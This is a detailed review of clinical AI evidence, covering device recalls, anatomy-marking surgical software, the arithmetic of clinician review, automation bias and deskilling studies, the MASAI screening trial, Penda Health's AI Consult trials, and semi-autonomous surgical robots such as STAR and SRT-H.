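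Recalls are firmer evidence than reports because a company or regulator has decided that something needs correcting. In August 2025, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale published a letter in *JAMA Health Forum* that matched AI devices authorised by the FDA with the agency's recall records. Reuters reported that they found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. Of those recalls, 43 percent came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

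That 43 percent is a share of recalls, and most AI devices have never been recalled. It may also exaggerate how quickly AI devices fail. The number of authorised AI devices doubled after 2022, so many are recent, and a device authorised eighteen months ago cannot yet have been recalled in its third year. A fair comparison would follow AI devices and other devices for the same length of time after authorisation. Recalls also range from software updates to the removal of products from hospitals, so the number of recalls is a poor measure of how many patients were at risk.

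We would still expect early recalls if problems come to light only when hospitals start using a product. Most AI devices reach the US market without a required test on patients, because the maker can show that the device is similar enough to one already on sale, which may have had no AI. Alexander Everhart, who studies device regulation at Washington University, told Reuters that the traditional approach was not up to the task. The FDA also has fewer people to look for problems. About 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one of its main review units left or lost their jobs in early 2025, according to current and former staff. The health department's spokesperson replied that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product and is still recruiting.

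### Marking anatomy on live video

AI can also mark anatomy directly on the picture the surgeon is watching, which avoids registration. Researchers have worked on this especially for gallbladder removal. The surgeon has to cut the small duct that connects the gallbladder to the main bile duct, and the most feared mistake is to cut the main duct instead. That mistake can cause infection, liver damage and years of further operations.

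The usual protection is a rule called the critical view of safety. Before cutting anything, the surgeon clears away fat and scar tissue, separates the lower part of the gallbladder from the liver, and confirms that only two structures, one duct and one artery, enter the gallbladder. The rule works well when surgeons follow it, but inflammation can make the view hard to achieve. Surgeons who have mistaken one duct for the other may also feel sure that they have achieved it.

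To train a guidance model, experts outline safe areas, dangerous areas or particular organs on thousands of still images from recorded operations. The model learns to estimate the probability that each point in a new image belongs to one of these categories. Many times a second, the software colours the points whose probability is above a chosen threshold. One such model, GoNoGoNet, marks a "go" zone where dissection is thought to be safe and a "no-go" zone where it is not.

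A surgeon can check this kind of guidance far more easily than a navigation system's icon. If the software colours part of the liver as bile duct, the surgeon can see the mistake. With TruDi, the important artery is hidden behind bone, which is why the surgeon is using the system. But a video model can only mark what the camera shows. When scar tissue buries the main bile duct, the model has little more information than the surgeon, and those are the operations in which help would be most useful.

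Most published tests of these models compare their colouring with outlines drawn by experts. Counting the share of points a model gets right can overstate its performance. If the bile duct takes up 2 percent of the picture, a model that never marks it is still right on 98 percent of the points. Measures of overlap are better, but they treat all errors alike, even though colouring a strip of duct as safe is much worse than leaving some safe tissue uncoloured. Experts also disagree about where the safe area ends, so part of what looks like error may reflect that disagreement.

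Showing that the models prevent injuries would take a very large trial. Suppose that surgeons injure the main duct in 3 of every 1,000 operations and that the software halves this rate. A trial would then need about 15,600 patients in each group, or more than 31,000 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. No trial of that size appears to have been published. Smaller trials can test whether surgeons using the software reach the critical view more often or change a planned cut. Those results would be useful, but they would not establish that the software prevents injuries.

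Similar software is already on sale for a simpler task, numbing a nerve with a needle. The FDA's list includes ScanNav Anatomy Peripheral Nerve Block, authorised in October 2022, and Nerveblox, authorised in August 2025. Both highlight structures on a live ultrasound picture for the doctor before the injection. An anaesthetist can usually pause, move the probe and look again, so a wrong label is easier to catch than during an operation in which the patient is bleeding.

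### Showing the surgeon what the software doesn't know

A single icon or a crisp coloured edge doesn't show the surgeon how accurate it is. A navigation system could instead draw a circle around the instrument's tip, as wide as the likely error. If the circle overlapped the carotid artery, the surgeon would know that the instrument might already be at the artery, even though the icon was on the safe side of the bone. The circle should grow when registration is poor or the forehead tracker moves. A fixed circle based on laboratory tests would give the surgeon false confidence in those cases.

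Alerts need the same allowance. If an alarm sounds when the icon is 2 mm from an artery, but the display is off by 2 mm, the instrument may already be touching the artery. An instrument moving at 10 mm a second, with its position updated ten times a second, can also travel another 1 mm between updates, before the surgeon has begun to react. An alarm set at 5 mm would be safer in theory, but the sinuses are so cramped that it might sound through much of the operation, and surgeons would learn to ignore it as nurses ignore sepsis alerts. Only better registration would make alarms both earlier and less frequent.

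For video models, the most important design choice is probably how to show tissue the model can't identify. If the software leaves that tissue uncoloured, a hurried surgeon may take the lack of a warning as permission to cut. A separate marking for "cannot tell" would be clearer, much as IDx-DR reports that a photograph is too poor to assess instead of reporting a healthy eye. The software could also hide the "go" zone when the view is bloody or unlike its training videos, but keep showing the dangerous area, because a bile duct injury from wrongly marking tissue as safe is much worse than a short delay from a false warning.

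Percentages help only if they match how often the model is right. Labels given an 80 percent probability should be correct about 80 percent of the time, in inflamed gallbladders as well as easy ones, and developers can check this on recorded operations before release. Few surgeons will want to read numbers during a dissection, so the display could show probability as shading instead. Two or three levels are probably as many as surgeons could use, and a test with surgeons at work should determine how many to include. The test should include some deliberately wrong markings, because automation bias may lead surgeons to follow a marking shaded as highly probable even when what they see contradicts it.

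## Clinicians and AI checking each other, 2023–2026

The usual safeguard for medical AI is a clinician who reviews its output before anyone acts on it. The clinician corrects some of the AI's errors but sometimes rejects correct advice, and the harm from those rejections can outweigh the benefit of the corrections.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose that the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The clinician corrects a share *d* of those errors and wrongly overrides a share *o* of the correct answers. Together they are wrong at the rate

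e(1 − d) + (1 − e)o

The first term covers the AI's errors that the clinician misses, and the second covers the errors that the clinician adds. Suppose an AI is wrong 5 percent of the time, and a clinician catches 60 percent of its errors but overrides 4 percent of its correct answers. In 10,000 cases, the AI alone makes 500 errors. The clinician corrects 300 of them but changes 380 of the 9,500 correct answers to wrong ones. That leaves 580 errors, or 5.8 percent, which is worse than the AI alone.

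Review reduces errors only if d/o is greater than (1 − e)/e. With an AI that is wrong 5 percent of the time, the clinician must be more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. The requirement gets stricter as the AI improves:

| AI's error rate | Error rate after review (d = 60%, o = 4%) | Override rate below which review helps (d = 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11.2% | 15% |
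| 10% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 4.4% | 0.6% |

This clinician improves on any AI that is wrong more than 6.25 percent of the time and makes a better one worse.

The formula weights all errors equally, which often understates the value of the clinician's review. In the example, review would still be worthwhile if the 300 errors it removed were on average at least 1.3 times as harmful as the 380 it added. A radiologist whose review catches missed cancers but leads to some unnecessary scans probably meets that standard. The formula also compares the pair only with the AI alone, and a clinician working without AI might do worse than either.

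A clinician's catch rate *d* varies with how much the clinician trusts the AI. Researchers have studied this by giving doctors wrong advice on purpose.

### Radiologists given wrong ratings

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram appeared beside a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had made the rating wrong for 12 of the last 40.

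| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the advice was wrong. All three groups also departed from correct advice nearly one time in five. The fake AI was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, so accepting every rating would give an error rate of 30 percent. The formula gives an error rate of 29 percent for the very experienced radiologists, the only group to improve on the fake AI, and 38 percent for the inexperienced ones.

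The experiment probably overstates how badly AI advice misleads radiologists in practice. It compared right advice with wrong advice, so it can't show how many of the same mammograms the radiologists would have misread unaided. Neighbouring ratings on the scale may also lead to the same treatment. On the other hand, people should become suspicious fairly soon of an AI that is wrong 30 percent of the time. Real products are wrong less often, so their users have less reason to stay alert.

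In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 scans both with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless structure as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called the scans normal in 19 of 30 readings both times. This comparison is cleaner evidence that the false marks changed readers' minds, but with only nine readers in total, the finding that experts seemed unaffected is based on very few people.

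### Doctors advised by language models

A large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, is a program that learns from huge amounts of text and answers in ordinary sentences. The model's advice may be harder to check than a mark on a scan, because it comes with fluent reasons and a doctor may have to look up each one.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled physicians trained in AI literacy. The training may still have reduced the effect, but only a comparison with untrained doctors could show that. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation in which a model made suggestions while doctors questioned the patient, also found signs that doctors relied on the model too much.

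Automation bias is hard to measure. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, researchers gave radiology residents wrong advice about breast images and counted every answer that matched it as automation bias. That count includes ordinary errors, because some residents would have made the same mistake without any advice.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included a baseline. Wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy well below that baseline, while correct advice reportedly raised the probability of a correct decision tenfold. A probability above 10 percent can't rise tenfold, so that figure is probably an odds ratio.

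Doctors also fail to use good advice. In a trial published in 2024, 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour, half of them with access to GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores for diagnostic reasoning as 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92 percent, according to Sánchez. In the terms of the formula, the doctors lost more by overriding the model when it was right than they gained by catching its errors. But someone had already gathered and written down the facts of each case, which is a large part of a doctor's job, so the model's score does not mean it could replace the doctor in a clinic.

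Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring but narrower. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot used before patients saw a specialist. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, so the doctors were probably not copying its assessments wholesale. This test would not detect a few copied errors among many sound notes, and the researchers did not deliberately give the doctors wrong advice.

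### Colonoscopy without the AI

Automation bias affects decisions while the AI is running, whereas deskilling would appear when it is switched off. The best-known evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

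AI that marks possible growths on the video raises this rate. Sánchez cites two randomised trials, one of 685 patients in which it rose from 40.4 to 54.8 percent, and one of 1,058 patients in which it rose from 20.3 to 29.1 percent. Most of the extra adenomas in the first trial were small, and neither trial measured whether fewer people got cancer.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how getting used to AI affected doctors' examinations without it, comparing 1,443 such examinations at four Polish centres from the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network, so chance is an unlikely explanation.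 The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

After the AI was introduced, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used it. This makes it less likely that doctors reserved the AI for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, which would have lowered the adenoma detection rate among the other patients.

Deskilling is a plausible explanation because a doctor who expects the software to mark growths may search the screen less thoroughly. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the AI, so anything else that changed at the four centres in those months could have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, pointed to one such change in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025). The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, of which 734 used AI and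 648 did not. Doctors with that many more patients may look less carefully at each one, with or without AI.

Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may have stopped trying as hard rather than lost a skill in the sense that Bainbridge meant. Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to forget how to find an adenoma. Reduced effort would probably be easier to reverse than a lost skill. The study's conclusion refers to a negative effect on "endoscopist behaviour". Testing the doctors again after some months without AI would help to separate the two explanations.

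A commentary published with the study, quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025), called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling, which is too strong for a before-and-after comparison. One reaction collected by the Science Media Centre in London argued that deskilling matters even if more cancer is found overall, because an unsupervised AI could repeat its own mistakes on a massive scale. This concern matters most if hospitals expect doctors to supervise the AI, because a doctor who no longer searches the screen can't notice what the software has missed.

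Later research has not settled whether clinicians lose skill by using AI. Sánchez, who updated his search in August 2026, still based the case for lost skill on this one study and treated it as a reason for further research. But some later evidence suggests that clinicians in Kenya learned from an AI that checked their work.

### MASAI and the second radiologist

Sweden's breast screening programme normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The software also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

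The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this system or to standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) added the interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

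| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers. False alarms barely changed, at 772 with AI and 765 without. This is a good result for a health service short of radiologists.

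The effect on missed cancers is less certain. The rate of interval cancers was 12 percent lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The trial therefore met its goal of showing that the rate had not risen by 20 percent or more, but it did not show that the rate fell. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless carried the subtitle "Fewer missed cancer cases".

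The rates work out at about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterward. The next screening round would probably have found some of the remaining 65 anyway, so those women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused illness, and treating those does harm. The higher sensitivity doesn't show whether the extra detection helped, because finding more harmless cancers would also raise it. Encouragingly, most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the AI group had fewer large interval cancers. None of the analyses measured deaths from breast cancer.

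MASAI also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from sorting the mammograms and how much from highlighting suspicious areas, because the women in the AI group got both.

### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a language model to check its clinicians' work. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year of supervised practice and must deal with every kind of illness. In 2024 Penda gave them an assistant that commented on a visit when they clicked a button. They used it in only about 60 percent of visits.

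In January 2025 Penda introduced a version, called AI Consult, that runs in the background. It works as follows:

1. The clinician finishes typing in an important field of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, and moves to the next one.
2. The software sends the record so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with a summary of local guidelines.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.
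4. Green appears as a tick and yellow as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.
5. The clinician decides whether to change anything. A change triggers another check.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* how testing with clinicians shaped these steps. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Penda added the green tick later because, without it, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. The model's alerts about patient history also called for more detail than clinicians in a busy clinic could collect, so Penda relaxed the threshold for those alerts.

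Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had it then rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Korom and colleagues report that these clinicians avoided one diagnostic error per 18.1 visits and one treatment error per 13.9. These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35 to 29 percent of visits and treatment errors from about 57 to 49 percent.

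The high starting rates help explain why the tool worked. The formula for review also applies when AI checks a clinician, with *e* as the clinician's error rate. If the clinician's diagnosis is wrong 35 percent of the time, the checking process needs to be only about twice as likely to change a wrong diagnosis as to spoil a right one. For a doctor reviewing an AI that is wrong 5 percent of the time, the required ratio is 19.

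Two problems weaken the ratings as evidence. The physicians judged written records, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the writing and not in the care. Two physicians rating the same visit also agreed only modestly about whether it contained an error. In follow-up calls about a week later, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent of the others said they were not feeling better, a small difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39 percent of patients answered the call.

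OpenAI, which sells the model, paid for the study, selected the physicians who rated the visits, and took part in the analysis and writing. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much OpenAI's involvement could have biased the result, but that involvement was a good reason to want an independent trial.

In the early weeks, clinicians using AI Consult left a red alert unresolved in 35 to 40 percent of visits, about the same as in the comparison group, where the software recorded alerts without showing them. Penda then coached clinicians and showed each of them how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20 percent with AI Consult and stayed at about 40 percent without it. Visits also took longer with the tool, at a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

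An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died in the first weeks of the study, after the model had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another breathing check. Penda could not tell whether the clinician ever saw them, because the alerts did not yet appear reliably. In the comparison group, a young adult with chest pain died after the model had produced alerts that no one could see.

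The clinicians also seemed to learn. The share of visits in which the model's first response was red fell from 45 to 35 percent with AI Consult and did not fall in the comparison group. This suggests that people can improve when an AI comments on work they have already done, whereas the Polish doctors had an AI that did part of the search for them. But nobody tested the Kenyan clinicians without the tool, and some may just have learned what to type to avoid a pop-up.

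### The independent trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports another trial of AI Consult, run between April and July 2025, this time with patients' health as the main outcome. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

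The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment counted as having failed if, for example, the patient came back with the same symptoms or needed emergency care. It failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent).

After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI Consult, although the raw figures had shown more failures with it. This can happen because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 585 of the 675 patients were in the comparison group, and at another only 24 of 353 were. The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but its confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower odds to 8 percent higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

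The trial could reliably detect only a very large effect, a halving of treatment failures from 2 to 1 percent. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a modest change in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial also began in the same network four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult for weeks. If they had learned from it, the difference between the groups would shrink.

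Experts again rated the records of clinicians with AI Consult as better, including the diagnoses and treatment plans. They also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92 percent and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4 percent. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 percent of cases, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent, and the experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28 percent. Partial compliance was a larger problem than outright refusal, because even if every refusal was unjustified, at least 484 of the 716 unjustified choices came from clinicians who had followed some of the advice. Unlike in the earlier study, the clinicians had no extra incentives to respond.

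Michigan Public (2026) reported a case in which a clinician acted on feedback from AI Consult. Njeri, a clinical officer, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope that suggested an infant had a heart defect, and a specialist confirmed it. She credited AI Consult's check of her work and said she would have missed the defect "on any other day".

### A clinician in every decision or separate roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have argued that doctors and AI should often have separate roles instead of working on the same task. The AI might handle the cases or steps it does reliably, and the doctor the rest. The experiments with GPT-4 and with wrong mammogram ratings support their concern about shared tasks, because doctors rejected good advice and accepted bad advice.

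Breast screening offers the best support for their remedy. MASAI separated the roles only partly, since a radiologist still read every mammogram and saw the software's marks. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, separated them further. Its radiologists did not see the AI's results when they made their own judgments, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, so the AI could not sway them at that stage. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in this study one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many. Both results met the study's standard for being no worse than two radiologists.

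Keeping a clinician in every decision makes more sense when the AI lacks information that the clinician can get. AI Consult sees only what the clinician types. In three of the 12 patient safety reports in the first Kenyan study, no model could have helped because the necessary details never reached the record or the patient left too soon. The infant's heart defect could be heard only with a stethoscope. A clinician can also notice that a patient looks much sicker than the record suggests. Errors the AI makes because it lacks such information may be few but serious, which the formula does not reflect.

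Supporters of universal review also worry that a fault in widely used software may repeat the same error at every hospital that runs it, while a radiologist's blind spot affects only that radiologist's patients. This is a good reason for people to monitor the AI's results, but it doesn't require them to approve every case. One radiologist sees too few cases to notice a small rise in missed cancers. Regular audits of a random sample from many hospitals would probably find it sooner, without adding overrides to every decision.

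Separate roles also have a weakness, because someone has to decide in advance which cases are safe to leave to the AI. If the software gives a cancer a low score, that mammogram gets less human attention than before. MASAI could check for this by counting interval cancers over two years. Few other uses of medical AI have such a clear way to find out later what the software missed.

The case for separate roles is therefore strong for mammograms, where the task is narrow and repeated and errors are eventually discovered, but weak for general practice, where the trials tested AI only as a check on a clinician. Who should be liable for an AI error that a clinician misses is a separate, legal question.

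### Judging first, showing uncertainty and practising without AI

Having clinicians record their own judgment before they see the AI's advice can reduce automation bias. A doctor who has already chosen a diagnosis can compare it with the advice. The hospital also gets a record of how often the clinician and the AI were each right, and of when the AI's advice changed the clinician's decision. It could use this record to estimate *d* and *o* for its own staff. AI Consult has this order built in, because the model responds only to what the clinician has written.

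Clinicians who judge a case before seeing the AI's answer can still defer to it afterward. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms, then reconsidered after seeing the AI's answer. Some changed a rating because they had overlooked something the AI flagged, others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. A resident who becomes more confident without looking at the image again has learned nothing new about the patient and may be less willing to reconsider later.

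Another proposal is to show how certain the AI is. As with guidance during surgery, this helps only if the stated certainty matches how often the AI is right. AI Consult's colours, which show how serious a concern is, passed a similar test for diagnosis. Physicians found diagnostic errors in 46 percent of visits that ended with a red diagnosis alert, 35 percent of those that ended in yellow and 21 percent of those that ended in green. For the choice of tests, the figures were 29, 33 and 31 percent, so the colour was almost no help in identifying errors. A hospital should check such signals separately for each kind of advice before relying on them.

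Explanations are a poor substitute for a reliable measure of certainty. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, showing the AI's reasons does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. People also defer more when an answer is hard to verify. A short explanation that points to a fact the doctor can check, such as a blood result, should therefore help more than a long argument.

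Neither remedy would maintain a skill that the clinician no longer uses. That would take regular practice without AI. Colonoscopy centres could switch the software off on randomly chosen days, which would provide the practice and also show whether detection without it was falling. But patients examined on those days would lose the AI's help, which raised the detection rate by 9 and 14 percentage points in the two randomised trials. Doctors could practise on recorded examinations with known adenomas without depriving patients of that help, though searching a recording is easier than searching while steering the camera.

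A single doctor cannot quickly produce enough data to measure a loss of skill. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a centre would need roughly 820 examinations without AI in each period. Centres would have to pool their results and start recording them before introducing AI, because nobody can measure earlier performance afterward.

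## Robots that carry out surgical steps themselves, 2016–2026

With most of the 49 surgical robots that Lee and colleagues reviewed, the surgeon makes or steers every movement. The seven at Levels 2 and 3 can do part of the work themselves, mostly in narrow jobs:

| Robot | Level | What it does itself |
|---|---|---|
| Senhance | 2 | Moves the camera during keyhole surgery |
| CorPath GRX | 2 | Makes preset movements that help steer instruments through blood vessels |
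| AquaBeam | 2 | Removes prostate tissue with a water jet, following a treatment map |
| TMINI | 2 | Corrects for the surgeon's hand movements while the surgeon holds the tool in knee surgery |
| iSR'obot Mona Lisa 2.0 | 3 | Proposes where to take prostate samples and positions the needle guide |
| TSolution One | 3 | Plans and mills bone for hip and knee replacement |
| ARTAS iX | 3 | Finds and extracts hair follicles for transplants |

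None of the seven robots sutures, and only AquaBeam removes tissue from a soft internal organ by itself. TSolution One is a descendant of ROBODOC. With all seven, the surgeon reviews the plan or action and decides whether the robot should go ahead.

Lee and colleagues finished searching in December 2023, so their list leaves out later clearances. The general picture has probably not changed much, since the January 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* still puts most commercial systems at Level 0.

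Laboratories have tried more ambitious automation, but seldom on living subjects. *Intraoperative Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Robotic Surgery* (Vasey, Lippert and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 129 studies up to May 2022. Nine in ten used computer simulations or artificial materials, four used live pigs, and none involved a human patient.

### How STAR sews bowel

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) joins two cut ends of intestine, an operation called an anastomosis. A gap between stitches can let the contents of the bowel leak into the abdomen, which can be fatal. Bowel stretches and moves with every breath, so unlike ROBODOC, which worked on bone, STAR cannot follow a path planned from a scan made before the operation.

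The first version of the robot STAR worked on bowel that surgeons had lifted out through an open cut and held still. *Supervised autonomous robotic soft tissue surgery* (2016) claimed that its results were better than those of expert surgeons, both in tissue removed from pigs and in living pigs. Children's National, the hospital that helped develop STAR, announced in *Supervised autonomous in vivo robotic surgery on soft tissues is feasible* that it "removes the surgeon's hands from the procedure". But a person monitored each step of the sewing, and the robot completed only 57.8 percent of its stitches without an adjustment.

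The researchers also found no significant difference between STAR and surgeons in misplaced needles, and took this as a sign that the robot was as dexterous as an expert. A small study can easily miss a real difference, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. One researcher described their goal more modestly, as "the equivalent of a fancy sewing machine", in Medical Xpress' *Scientists program robot for 'soft tissue' surgery* (2016).

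The second version worked through small openings, inside a body that was breathing. Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, describe the following procedure:

1. A surgeon cuts the bowel, hangs the two ends from the wall of the abdomen with temporary stitches, and places fluorescent markers at the corners.
2. A near-infrared camera follows the markers. A neural network uses their movement over the last two seconds to judge whether the bowel has stopped moving between breaths.
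3. When it has, a second camera projects a pattern of light onto the bowel to measure its shape in three dimensions.
4. The software proposes two plans with stitches 3 mm apart, one of them with extra stitches at the corners, where leaks are harder to prevent. It discards plans in which the tool would probably hit the tissue.
5. The operator chooses a plan.
6. The robot moves to the first position, fires a needle through both layers of bowel, waits for an assistant to clear the loose thread, and pulls the stitch tight.
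7. The camera checks the markers again. If any has moved more than 3 mm, the robot recommends a new plan, which the operator must approve.

If the robot missed a stitch, the operator shifted the tool by a few millimetres and had the robot try again.

### How often people had to help STAR

Saeidi and colleagues compared STAR with surgeons on artificial bowel that moved as if the patient were breathing, then tested STAR in four live pigs. A fifth pig had the same operation by hand.

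| | Operations | Stitches | Corrections per stitch | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, artificial bowel | 5 | 118 | 0.17 | 55 minutes |
| Da Vinci, artificial bowel | 4 | 139 | 0.44 | 32 minutes |
| Hand-held keyhole tools, artificial bowel | 4 | 111 | 1.03 | 51 minutes |
| STAR, live pigs | 4 | 86 | 0.34 | 62 minutes |
| Hand-held keyhole tools, live pig | 1 | 21 | 0.43 | 26 minutes |

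The surgeons' corrections and STAR's are not quite comparable. Surgeons who pulled a needle back out and tried again had noticed the mistake themselves, whereas STAR needed a person to notice the mistake and move the tool. STAR's low figure therefore reflects the performance of the robot and its supervisor together.

The paper also reports that STAR spaced its stitches more evenly than the surgeons did. It measures evenness by dividing the standard deviation of the spacing by the average spacing, which gives 26 percent for STAR and 41 percent for surgeons using da Vinci. For the same variation in millimetres, this measure gives a better score to stitches that are farther apart. The da Vinci stitches were about half as far apart as STAR's, and their spacing varied less in millimetres, with a standard deviation of 0.65 compared with 0.80. STAR's stitches were farther apart because its target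 was 3 mm. But if the widest gap is the most likely to leak, the percentages overstate STAR's performance.

In the live pigs, the operator adjusted 29 of STAR's 86 stitches, ranging from 4 of 24 in one pig to 11 of 24 in another. The average adjustment was 3.9 mm, more than the planned distance between stitches. For safety, the operator also fine-tuned the robot's position before the first stitch and had to approve the firing of the needle. So even the 66 percent of stitches that needed no adjustment were less autonomous than those in artificial bowel.

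All four pigs survived the one-week study, and their wounds healed much like the one the surgeon had sewn. In pressure tests, the surgeon's join and two of STAR's held at 1.2 pounds per square inch, the highest pressure tested, but STAR's other two failed at 0.23 and 0.12. Saeidi and colleagues write that STAR could match expert surgeons on measures that include leak-free joins. Four joins and a single comparison are too few to support that claim, and the pressure results slightly favor the surgeon.

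The whole operation took about four hours, of which STAR's sewing took one. Surgeons did the rest, including the cutting.

### SRT-H, a robot that learned by copying

STAR's engineers wrote most of its sewing procedure as explicit rules. The Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (*SRT-H*) instead uses two neural networks that learned to copy people. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) used them to control a da Vinci robot during the part of a gallbladder removal in which the duct and the artery are closed with metal clips and cut.

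According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the work, the high-level network processes the five latest camera images every three seconds. It outputs the next task (such as "grab gallbladder"), a yes-or-no flag for whether something needs correcting, and a correction (such as "move right arm to the right"). The flag determines whether the low-level network receives the task or the correction. The low-level network combines that instruction with images from the main camera and two small cameras on the robot's wrists to produce about two seconds of movement.

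The training data came from around 17 hours of recordings in which people controlled the robot through 17 steps on gallbladders from 34 pigs. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports roughly 16,000 labelled sequences, while the researchers' web page for *SRT-H* (2025) gives about 18,000 demonstrations. The researchers also deliberately missed grasps or misaligned the grippers, then recorded the correction, so the networks had examples of recovering from mistakes.

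Kim and colleagues then tested the robot on eight gallbladders it had not trained on. It completed all 17 steps on all eight. People loaded new clips and changed the tools, as a nurse would, but nobody corrected its movements. In one recording, the clip applier moves toward both tubes at once, and the high-level network redirects it to one. In others, the robot overshoots a tube or fails to grip the gallbladder, and tries again.

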